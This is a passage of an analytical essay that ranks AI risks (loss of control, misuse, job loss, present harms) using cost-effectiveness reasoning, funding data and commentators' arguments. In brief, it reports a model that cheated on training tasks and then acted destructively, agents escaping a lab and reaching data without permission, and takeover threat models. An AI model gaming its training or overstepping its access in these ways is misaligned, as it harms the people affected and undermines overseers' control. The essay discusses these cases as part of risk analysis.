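The percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. An extra $1 million is a 10 per cent increase for a field that receives $10 million a year, but only 0.1 per cent for one that receives $1 billion. A field's existing funding matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources achieves about as much as the last. If so, when a field's resources double, the next dollar does half as much good.

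### A worked example

Few people actually try to solve the equation, as Thing of Things' *Effective Altruism* points out. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done per 1% of the problem solved | 100 units | 10 units |
| Share solved per 1% more resources | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Already spent | $200 million | $500 million |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 0.5% | 0.2% |
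| Good done by an extra $1 million | 1.0 unit | 0.6 units |

The last row is the product of the three factors: 100 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1.0 for A, and 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6 for B. A scores higher even though B is 15 times as tractable. But if 1 per cent more resources would solve only 0.01 per cent of A, its score falls to 0.5, below B's, and for a problem like alignment nobody could tell whether the right figure was 0.01 or 0.02 per cent.

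80,000 Hours scores the factors on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten. It treats a gap of three points or less as a close call, and A leads B by less than half a point.

The order also depends on how much a donor has to give. Suppose tractability stays constant as money arrives, so that doubling the spending on either problem halves the value of an extra $1 million. A small donor should give everything to A, but once A has received another $133 million, the two problems are equally good uses of money. A funder with $300 million would do best to give $200 million to A and $100 million to B, at which point an extra $1 million would do 0.5 units of good in either. Ranking A first therefore doesn't justify a large funder giving B nothing, even if every number were certain.

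### How 80,000 Hours ranks AI problems

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* ranks three problems almost equally at the top: loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power, and engineered pandemics. Using AI to seize power or engineer a virus is a form of misuse, so this list does not simply rank loss of control above misuse.

The charity considers all three risks extremely important because they could be existential. It calculates that cutting the chance of human extinction by one percentage point is equivalent to saving 80 million lives, even without counting future generations. It also considers all three neglected, estimating that about 1,000 people research AI alignment and control and that only tens of people work directly on preventing AI-enabled concentration of power.

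Neglectedness has already changed one ranking of AI risks. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), the charity 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs near the top and suggested that working on them might be even more important than working on AI takeover, especially because so few people did. If 50 people work on power grabs and 1,000 on alignment and control, one more person is a 2 per cent increase in the smaller field and a 0.1 per cent increase in the larger. That person would then do as much good in either field even if power grabs were only a twentieth as important, or a twentieth as tractable. The charity conceded that the issue might look less pressing once more people had studied it.

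80,000 Hours leaves job loss off its main list. It argues that advanced AI could have much wilder consequences well before mass unemployment becomes a serious risk, though it acknowledges that many people think of job loss first. The closest problem it lists is gradual disempowerment, the process described by Kulveit and colleagues. It considers this an emerging problem, where the right person might have an even greater impact than on the top three.

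Longtermism only partly explains this sort of ranking, though critics often blame it. 80,000 Hours writes that if it cared only about people alive today but still expected transformative AI as soon as 2030, risks from AI and pandemics would plausibly remain its top issues. Its ranking therefore seems to depend more on that forecast than on longtermism. If it gave up both, along with its focus on catastrophes and its tolerance for uncertain projects, factory farming and global health would move up. It is also "pretty sure" that its present order is wrong in some ways.

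### Where Coefficient Giving puts its money

Coefficient Giving shows its priorities mainly through its grants. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these totals:

| Money committed | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

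In August 2026 it committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

Coefficient Giving is making the increase mainly because its staff think transformative AI may arrive within a few years and expect many new donors. They want organisations to grow now so that they can use the new donors' money well later. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more than one in two years. Coefficient Giving is also increasing its grants for global health and farm animals. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the grantmaker's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, have so far given more to global health than to any other cause.

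Coefficient Giving and the careers charity 80,000 Hours agree on a good deal, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. 80,000 Hours names Coefficient Giving among the organisations whose research and advice it mainly relies on.

### The safety leaders' survey

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, asked attendees how their community should change its use of resources. The published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers. Each rated several kinds of work from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

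Work to prevent people from using AI to take over scored highest, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more of it. Work to improve the long-term future, beyond mere survival, scored +0.51. Preventing a takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, a slight preference for spending less.

That last result can be consistent with the same group's median estimate of a 25 per cent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, because the survey asked about a change from the present allocation. Someone can think misaligned AI is the greatest danger and still want the next dollar to go elsewhere. One respondent applied this reasoning to bioterrorism, arguing that the community should spend less on it because national security agencies would probably deal with it. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected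 it later leaned clearly towards less.

The respondents also chose up to three specialisms that they thought most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14.

The sample is narrow. The organisers chose whom to invite, people who consider existential risk unimportant had little reason to come, and the published answers come only from those who consented. One critic estimated that the invited circle represents perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and pointed out that prominent members had circulated memos urging more work on human takeover. An organiser replied that attendees' votes determined which memos were most visible, and that many people had probably answered before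 reading them.

The wording also let respondents make different assumptions about the budget. Those who assumed it was fixed had to take from one kind of work to give to another, while those who assumed it would grow could vote for more of everything. A score of −0.14 could easily come from a mixture of the two. The survey is a useful sign that some people close to the field think it has neglected human misuse of power, but it covers only how one community should divide its own effort, so it cannot be used to rank loss of control against job loss or present harms.

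### Spending on each harm

The best funding figures are for loss of control, though even these are rough. 80,000 Hours puts government and grant funding for alignment and control at about $1 billion a year and calls this an upper estimate. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to commit that much in 2026, but its total also covers work on security and training. Many of its grants also last several years, including more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The amount committed in a year can therefore be much higher than the amount researchers spend that year.

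Public funding is much smaller. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, February 2026) put the fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute at over £27 million, enough for about 60 alignment projects. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of it. Neither this figure nor the grant totals include what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

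How neglected biological misuse is depends on which spending counts. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spent about $130 billion on preventing and limiting disease outbreaks in 2024, but much of that would be little help against a new engineered virus. Weighted by relevance, the total is $1 billion to $10 billion, and the measures that seem most effective against the worst cases probably receive under $100 million. An extra $1 million would increase the largest of these figures by less than 0.001 per cent and the smallest by at least 1 per cent. A comparable figure for AI-enabled fraud and hacking would have to include what banks and software companies spend on protecting themselves.

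Philanthropic money for job loss is harder to find. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call for proposals offering $10 million to $30 million from Coefficient Giving for research on health and welfare in a world changed by AI. Helping poorer countries adapt to labour-market disruption is one of several topics. Even if labour received the full $30 million, that would be about 3 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

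The largest fund for the broader effects of AI on society appears to be Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, with $500 million to spend. *Humanity AI's First $18M*, a post by Granted AI on a commercial site for grant-seekers, describes a planned $10 million open call and the coalition's first awards, which include $3 million for public education about AI. If the coalition spends evenly over the next four years, it will give about $125 million a year. We cannot tell from that total how much will go to workers, discrimination or anything else.

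On these figures, philanthropists commit several times as much to preventing loss of control as to job loss and present harms combined. The ratio could be quite wrong, because universities, unions and civil rights groups work on labour and discrimination without labelling it AI work. These figures also leave out governments, which pay for most help to people without work.

### Guessing tractability

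80,000 Hours finds tractability the hardest of the three factors to score, because it requires predicting what future work will achieve. In global health, analysts can look at what past spending on malaria or tuberculosis accomplished. When a solution needs new techniques, the score is usually a judgement, ideally based on a survey of experts. On the charity's scale, doubling the resources devoted to a problem solves between 0.01 per cent of it and all of it, a 10,000-fold range. The MIT FutureTech study cannot provide a tractability score for AI risks, because it did not cover the cost of precautions.

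80,000 Hours scores a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. That is reasonable for a donor who supports many projects, but a field can then get a respectable score without ever having produced a partial success, which makes an over-optimistic guess hard to correct. Alignment research may be in this position. Many of its supporters hope that researchers can align the present generation of AI systems and use them to help align the next. Nobody will know how much of the problem this solves until researchers try it on systems more capable than they are.

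Several critics think the framework encourages people to rely too much on neglectedness because it is easier to count. *Against neglectedness* criticises 80,000 Hours for this. *Evaluation Frameworks* argues that the three factors are a proxy for what a donor cares about, the effect of the extra money. In the invented example, an extra $1 million would solve 0.01 per cent of problem A. A donor who knew that figure directly could multiply it by A's importance and get the same answer of 1.0 without knowing how much anyone had already spent.

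Neglectedness is a useful substitute for the value of an extra dollar when returns diminish smoothly, but some efforts need a minimum size. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, a blog post from September 2026, asks readers to sign up for a march on Washington about AI, which the organisers will hold only if 100,000 people sign. If only 50,000 sign, there will be no march, however neglected the cause, so the last few thousand signatures needed would be worth far more than the first few thousand. A treaty may work the same way, since an agreement that binds all but one of the leading countries might achieve very little. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns can sometimes increase but thinks this is uncommon for whole problems.

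### How quickly neglectedness changes

A score for neglectedness can go out of date within months. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI risk and global health were similar in scale and AI risk received 1 per cent as much money, extra work on AI risk would be about 100 times as effective. If funding for AI risk grew sixfold, as Coefficient Giving's has since 2024, while funding for global health stayed the same, that advantage would fall to about 17 times, which is still large. The comparison with other AI harms is much closer, and the same growth could easily reverse the ranking. A two-thirds increase in spending on problem A was enough to make problem B an equally good use of money.

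Far more money may follow. *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, worth about $37.8 billion at the company's valuation of $380 billion. At the $2 trillion valuation that some people expected in September, those shares would be worth about $200 billion. Anthropic has since gone public, and KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company itself has pledged 5 per cent of its shares. The pledges may not become grants, and the founders may give to causes that have nothing to do with AI.

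Funding for AI safety could also disappear. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next round depended on AI companies selling shares to the public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely those companies are to lose 80 per cent of their value within two years, and suspects that several large safety donors have much of their wealth tied up in AI. One person he consulted suggested that this might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. That seems right for loss of control, but less so for job loss, because workers could lose their jobs in the resulting recession just as donors had less to give.

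A field can also have plenty of money but too few people. Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on its work, and there was broad agreement in memos from the February summit that talent was scarcer than funding. In that case another $1 million achieves less than the formula suggests, while another capable researcher or manager achieves more. The donor's identity matters too. According to Astral Codex Ten, billionaires already cover most of the obvious AI safety causes, but political candidates and some partisan groups cannot accept certain kinds of institutional money. A small donor's $100 may do more for those candidates and groups than for a research institute with a $70 million grant.

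### Government money and the extra dollar

Job loss looks like the least neglected of these harms if government budgets count. 80,000 Hours puts US welfare spending at $1.7 trillion a year, so an extra $1 million would increase it by 0.00006 per cent. But most of that money supports people whose difficulties have nothing to do with AI, and the average effect of welfare spending is a poor guide to what an extra dollar could do. A donor could add $1 million to unemployment benefits, but spending it on research into which workers AI is displacing and what helps them might improve how the government spends far more than that. If $10 million of research made US welfare spending one ten-thousandth more effective, the gain would be worth $170 million a year.

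Large public budgets can therefore make a small contribution more valuable, if officials use the results. Officials may not use them, and governments' own labour economists may already be doing the work. These are questions about tractability, which total spending does not measure.

Indirect effort also complicates the case for prioritizing loss of control. AI companies want products that follow instructions, because customers will not pay for agents that ignore them, and some of that commercial work presumably helps with alignment. 80,000 Hours usually counts only people deliberately working on a problem, and accounts for everyone else by lowering its estimate of the problem's tractability. This method is consistent, but it makes the ranking depend even more on tractability, which is the hardest factor to estimate.

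Rankings also depend on how broadly someone defines each problem. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, because whoever defines them can pick out the most promising part. "Engineered pandemics" is a narrow part of misuse, whereas "job loss" covers every occupation in every country. A fairer comparison might be with preparing unemployment insurance for a sudden wave of layoffs among office workers, which might still rank below pandemics but would rank above job loss as a whole.

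### Shared remedies

All of these calculations start from a list of harms and estimate how much good a dollar would do against each, but some remedies work against several. The figures in this table, again invented, show the good done by spending $1 million on three projects.

| Project | Against misuse | Against loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud checks at banks | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
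| Alignment research | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

A funder who looks for the best remedy for each harm will choose fraud checks for misuse and alignment research for loss of control. Monitoring comes second both times and receives nothing, although it does the most good overall. To avoid this, the funder has to compare projects by their total benefit across all the harms. Scoring the harms more accurately would not fix the problem.

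Monitoring that stopped agents from reaching personal data without permission could have prevented the breach reported in Spain, whether or not a criminal was directing the agent. Repairing a flaw in widely used software likewise keeps out both human hackers and stray agents. For biological threats, 80,000 Hours recommends testing wastewater for unfamiliar genetic material that is spreading fast, stockpiling protective equipment and sterilising indoor air with ultraviolet light. These measures would help against a virus whether it came from a terrorist, an AI system, a laboratory accident or an animal.

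80,000 Hours says an ideal estimate of a problem's importance would include the benefits for other problems. In practice, it tells users of its scoring table to consider only the measure on which a problem matters most, since on a logarithmic scale the largest effect usually far outweighs the rest. This works when one benefit is ten times another, but it works badly for a remedy like monitoring, whose two benefits are about the same size.

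Side effects can also be harmful. Alignment research could make AI more obedient to whoever controls it, and 80,000 Hours warns that a dictator might then need far fewer loyal people to hold power. If monitoring did 0.4 units of harm by giving a few companies too much control over AI agents, its total would fall from 1.5 to 1.1, below that of alignment research. Funders also need to avoid counting one prevented disaster twice, since a pathogen that a rogue agent helped a terrorist make could count as both misuse and loss of control.

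## How prominent commentators reach their order

Most people who argue about AI in public rank its risks using one criterion, which they often leave unstated, and one or two beliefs about how AI will develop. Someone who accepts the criterion but rejects a belief can reach a different order. Few commentators work out how much good an extra dollar spent on each risk would do.

### Loss of control first

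Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, make the most extreme case for this order in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument starts with how developers make AI. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model behaves well in training, rather than writing goals into it, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting goals to resemble the intended ones only in situations like those in training. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy. People then invented sweeteners that contain almost none.

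Yudkowsky and Soares think that a system far more intelligent than people, with goals even slightly wrong, would have other uses for the land and energy people need, and would win any fight over those resources. Developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, so the methods would have to work the first time they are used on a system that can. On these premises, the worst possible outcome is also nearly certain, which leaves hardly anything to rank. They want an international ban on building superintelligence, enforced by monitoring large collections of AI chips.

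Others reach the same order with much lower probabilities. Axios collected several in September 2026.

| Person | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI causes human extinction | 10 to 20% |
| Elon Musk | AI catastrophe | As high as 20% |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |

The estimates concern different events, and only Hubinger's has a deadline. But a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone now alive means about 800 million expected deaths, as many as 16 pandemics that each killed 50 million people. Someone who thinks a pandemic much more likely could therefore still rank loss of control first because of its severity. Extinction would also be irreversible, which strengthens the case because nobody could learn from the mistake. Coxon made the comparison explicit in a post quoted in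 Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), writing that "no other human activity poses this level of danger".

Hubinger gave a more specific reason. NDTV quotes him as worrying about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. His ranking therefore depends on believing that self-improvement will continue and that alignment research will not keep up.

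The most useful objection comes from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who shares much of the worry. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that pessimists have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. They often argue that a system trained on many different tasks will learn to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. He says they assume that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike characters from the writing they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among them. Amodei thinks people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often a neat theory about AI behaviour turns out to be wrong.

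Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a messy set of motives is reassuring only if it includes a lasting concern for people. Amodei accepts a more moderate version of their argument. He agrees that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, that some of those behaviours will be persistent and destructive, and that this could be an existential danger in a powerful enough system. He describes an experiment in which Claude was told not to cheat but was trained on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated and then behaved destructively in other ways, apparently because it had concluded that it was a "bad person". Anthropic solved the problem by telling the model to cheat whenever it could, to help researchers understand the tasks. The experiment supports both sides, since nobody had predicted the problem but researchers found and fixed it.

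If Amodei is right, the probability of disaster falls from near certainty to something closer to Hubinger's 10 per cent. Loss of control can still rank first at that probability, but a worldwide ban is much harder to justify against a disaster that probably won't happen than against a near-certain one.

Hinton differs from Yudkowsky and Soares on whether the world will get a useful warning. In November he told the Guardian that an AI "Chernobyl" could come this year or next, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* (2026). He had in mind a worldwide power cut caused by an AI attack, or a hack that brought down the global payment system for a week. He expects the world to recover and its leaders to come to their senses, and he compared the summer's incidents to the lesser nuclear accident at Three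 Mile Island in 1979. If he is right that leaders would respond, society has a chance to act after a survivable disaster and before a permanent one, which weakens the argument from irreversibility.

The forecast is unusually easy to check because it expires at the end of 2027. Hinton has been wrong about timing before. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he admits that in 2016 he expected AI to replace most radiologists within five years, and that he was off by about a factor of three.

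Hinton also fits this group less neatly than his reputation suggests. He told Channel 4 News that there was a significant chance of superintelligent AI turning against humanity, as the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported. But he told the Guardian that failing to manage the risks would lead to a huge gap between rich and poor, mass unemployment and a broken society, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*. In an essay for Time at the end of 2025, he warned that AI would probably replace most jobs involving mundane intellectual work. He seems to see the race for profit as the common cause of these dangers. Slowing that race would reduce all of them, so their exact order matters less to someone who wants that remedy.

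Hubinger's view should change if alignment methods keep working on each new generation of models, or if self-improvement stalls. Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, had long believed that AI would improve gradually enough for people to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

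Yudkowsky and Soares think good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence about a strong one, so it is harder to say what would change their minds. Slower progress alone might not change them either. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with 20 people who study AI safety or campaign for it, after a run of setbacks for the movement. The title makes sense if they rank risks mainly by severity, since extinction would be just as severe ten years later.

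### Misuse first

In June 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told CNN that he was less worried about jobs than about people using powerful AI to do harm and a lack of guardrails on autonomous systems. Eadicicco and Stewart reported in *Google’s DeepMind CEO says there are bigger risks to worry about* that misuse concerned him most. He was thinking mainly of AGI, so he put misuse first more because of how severe it could become than because of the voice scams already under way. He wanted to keep powerful systems away from bad actors while leaving them open to everyone else, and hoped for an international agreement on how people may use them.

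His order also relied on optimism about jobs. Hassabis expected AI to change work enormously, but said that after earlier technologies "new, even better jobs" usually replaced some of those lost. He was less optimistic at Davos in January 2026. The Decoder's *Deepmind and Anthropic CEOs expect AI to hit entry-level jobs and internships* reports that he expected entry-level jobs and internships to suffer that year and had already seen signs of this at DeepMind. He still thought better jobs might appear in the near term, but said the arrival of AGI would put the labour market in uncharted territory.

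These statements are consistent, because job loss can come sooner and still be less severe than an engineered pandemic. But they weaken the case for his ranking. In 2025 he could treat job loss as a painful transition. If nobody knows whether new jobs will appear after AGI, job loss may last much longer, which would make it more severe.

Amodei argues that AI could make misuse much worse. The few people able to make a biological weapon usually have years of training, a career and a lot to lose, so they rarely want to kill strangers. People who do want to kill strangers usually lack the skill and discipline. The public is protected because few people have both the motive and the ability, and that protection would disappear if AI supplied the skill.

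Suppose that 1,000 people in the world want to cause mass death, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of managing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them succeeds that year is about 0.1 per cent. If AI raises each person's chance to one in 10,000, the yearly chance becomes

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent

and over five years it is about 39 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how a small improvement for each attacker can add up to a large risk for everyone else.

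Amodei thinks the best objection is that AI may make such an attack possible without making anyone want to carry it out. A biological attack could infect the attacker and would be hard to aim at particular people. It might also take months of patient work, which few disturbed people could keep up even with AI guidance. If only ten of the 1,000 would persist, the yearly chance in the example falls back to 0.1 per cent. Amodei replies that motives can change, that terrorists have shown great patience before, and that one successful attack is enough. He still thinks an attack probably won't happen immediately after it becomes widely possible.

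Better evidence about how much AI helps people cause harm could settle part of this disagreement. Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested models might double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial produced a lower best estimate of 1.4 times, but the two results need not conflict, because Anthropic may have measured different things. A trial in which novices successfully completed the whole sequence of tasks with current models would strengthen the case for putting misuse first, and one in which AI made little difference would weaken it.

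Better screening of DNA orders would also weaken the case for treating misuse as urgent. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. If governments required these companies to screen orders and nearly all of them began refusing such requests, amateurs would find it much harder to make a dangerous virus, however good their chatbot was.

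### Job loss first

Explicit arguments that job loss should come before the other harms are hard to find. Politicians and unions who campaign on jobs rarely compare job loss with pandemics or runaway AI. Senator Bernie Sanders perhaps comes closest. In October 2025 his committee staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, though they relied on ChatGPT to judge which occupations were at risk. But he also wants to ban superintelligence, which would address both job loss and loss of control, so he doesn't need to choose between them.

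The best case for this order draws on Amodei's essay, although he does not reach that conclusion himself. He first explains why earlier machines did not cause lasting unemployment. When a machine does 90 per cent of a job, a worker can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 per cent, so employers may need as many workers as before. Once a machine does nearly all of a job, people move to other work. About 250 years ago, 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms, and most of their descendants found jobs in factories and offices.

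Amodei thinks AI will break this pattern, partly because it is improving faster than people can retrain. It also affects finance, consulting and law at once, so a graduate shut out of one cannot easily switch to another. Developers identify each model's weaknesses and train the next one to fix them, which removes the 10 per cent of the work that used to keep people employed. He is especially concerned that AI is advancing from lower to higher levels of ability, because the people it displaces first may be those least able to move up.

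His essay also gives a reason to act on jobs early that doesn't depend on how bad unemployment is compared with extinction. He warns that economic disruption may force societies to deal with every other AI risk amid public anger and perhaps civil unrest. A government facing mass protests over unemployment might be unable to negotiate an AI treaty with China. If so, softening the effect on jobs would also help with misuse and loss of control, and even people who fear those risks more could rank job loss first.

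AI companies disagree about how many jobs will go. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and Shibu (2025), in *The CEO of Google's AI Initiative Is Worried About 2 Things*, adds that Amodei expected unemployment of up to 20 per cent. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said in June that the company had seen no evidence of this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, gave no number in his essay that month, *The Gentle Singularity*, but wrote that whole classes of jobs would disappear while the world grew rich so fast that governments could consider policies they never could before. Amodei and Altman seem to agree that many jobs will go, but to disagree about how quickly and how much it will hurt.

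Amodei has since clarified his forecast more than he has revised it. In January 2026 he wrote that some critics had overlooked the time range and thought he was describing the present, when he agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. At Davos that month he repeated the range of one to five years and said that Anthropic expected to need fewer junior and mid-level staff. The range ends in May 2030 if counted from May 2025, or in January 2031 if counted from Davos, and the forecast could never be proved wrong if the range restarted each time he repeated it.

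The early part of the range has passed without anything close to a halving. Even among young workers in the most exposed occupations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a fall of only about 11 per cent. Andrew Ng rejects talk of a job apocalypse altogether, and told R&D World that even in software "we cannot find enough skilled engineers". That shortage is compatible with the hiring gap, because firms can lack experienced engineers while turning beginners away.

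A more basic objection is that unemployment, however painful, leaves people alive and governments able to help them. Those who put jobs first have to reply that mass job loss might not be reversible, either because AI can do any new work that appears or because workers lose their political influence along with their wages. Their case would be much stronger if the gap spread from beginners to experienced staff, and much weaker if displaced workers kept finding comparable jobs within a year or so, even if many were displaced.

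### Present harms first

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people, puts present harms first for different reasons. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously but object to ranking them first by multiplying a 1 per cent chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, as longtermists do. They call this false precision because the 1 per cent, unlike the frequency of heads in a series of coin tosses, comes from asking experts about something that has never happened.

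They also argue that rights are not quantities to add up. On this view, a government may not tolerate discrimination against a welfare claimant even if it calculates that its effort would do more good elsewhere. They want AI policy to start from rights, evidence and the people affected, with methods such as assessing a system's effect on fundamental rights before anyone uses it.

A 10 per cent chance of killing everyone now alive would be a very serious risk even if future people didn't count, so the objection to unlimited future populations, though a good one, doesn't defeat Hubinger's argument. An appeal to rights doesn't clearly favour present harms either. If AI companies are exposing eight billion people to a one-in-ten chance of death without their consent, that looks like a violation of rights, and a worse one than most of those AlgorithmWatch investigates. Müller and Spielkamp would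 probably reply that nobody knows the chance is one in ten. The disagreement would then be about probability again, which their emphasis on rights was supposed to avoid.

Müller and Spielkamp make a better point about which risks people find easy to picture. They describe a chain that runs from human rights violations to weaker democracies, then to states that cannot cooperate and a world unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this route to collapse "comparably plausible" to misaligned AI, and suspect that forecasters neglect it because it is harder to model. Like Kasirzadeh's slow catastrophe, it would give longtermists a reason to work on present harms. But they offer no estimate for the chain, so their comparison is the same sort of unsupported judgement they criticise in others.

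New evidence may lead these commentators to extend their position rather than abandon it. They distrust opinion polls about hypothetical systems, but the break-in at Hugging Face was a documented event with a known victim. If AI agents started causing serious damage outside tests, AlgorithmWatch could add loss of control to its list of present harms.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar order for different reasons in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. After a capable model is invented, companies still have to build products, customers have to adopt them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Hospitals, banks and power companies move slowly because mistakes there can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think this gives people time to notice problems and keep control, and they consider catastrophic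 misalignment the most speculative of the dangers they discuss. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, entrenched discrimination, inequality, and job losses in particular occupations matter more.

They apply the same reasoning to misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, because the difference lies in what the user does with the email. The best defences are therefore often outside the model, such as filters that catch fraudulent email. This is a claim about tractability, and it is attractive because such filters also work against criminals who don't use AI.

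Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest where adoption is fast. The companies that build AI are also its keenest users, and OpenAI failed to supervise its own agents in the Hugging Face incident. Slow adoption in hospitals does not protect against agents that escape from a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the damage was limited and that the companies have since had strong incentives to improve their controls. They would have more reason to reconsider if power companies or armed forces quickly began handing important decisions to AI with little oversight.

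Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, regards superintelligence as a fairy tale. He finds the lesser harms worrying but "entirely avoidable". He points out that language models are only one kind of AI and that the systems that drive cars or study proteins owe little to them, so slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic would not stop progress elsewhere. He and Hinton disagree sharply about extinction, but both are willing to see the leading companies slow down, so their different rankings of the risks make little difference to that policy.

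### Declining to rank

Amodei doesn't give an overall order. He asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears in about 2027, and to consider what would worry a national security adviser. He lists five dangers: the country's own intentions, its use by people who want to cause destruction, its use by people who want to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very rapid change. These correspond roughly to loss of control, two kinds of misuse, job loss and concentrated wealth, and surprises. He takes them in sequence but doesn't rank them, each time supposing that people have dealt with the earlier dangers and asking what could still go wrong.

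The essay contains several partial rankings. Amodei thinks people should worry "likely substantially more" about AI being used to seize power than about individuals and small groups using it for destruction. Among the means of destruction, he puts biology first and cyberattacks well below it, because cyberattacks kill far fewer people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up. He also ranks those who might seize power by severity, with the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own.

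Amodei's proposed remedies imply another ranking, as did those in the 2023 pause letter. He wrote that refusing to sell China advanced chips and chip-making tools is perhaps the most important single action available. He wanted to start addressing loss of control with laws requiring companies to disclose their tests and problems, but thought the time for more specific legislation on biological weapons might be approaching. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, judged the remedies a better reason to read the essay than the warnings.

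He avoids a single order because reducing one risk can increase another. Building AI slowly enough to make it safe could let an autocracy take the lead, and strict measures against terrorism could lead to a surveillance state. A government that dealt only with its top priority might therefore end up worse off, even if it had ranked the harms correctly.

That is a good argument against treating a ranking as a complete plan, but Anthropic still has to decide how many people work on alignment and how many on catching criminals. When reducing one risk increases another, somebody must also decide which to accept more of. Amodei made that choice in January when he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because autocracies would carry on. He had promised to support stronger rules if stronger evidence appeared, and by September he was calling on the industry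 to slow down.

Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, scholars of technology ethics, made a more general plea for a truce in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023). They accept that people will keep disagreeing about how likely and severe particular risks are, but want to separate that disagreement from the politics of risk, meaning the competition over whose concerns get attention and whose motives deserve suspicion. They fear that otherwise the two sides will obstruct each other and nobody will manage either kind of risk.

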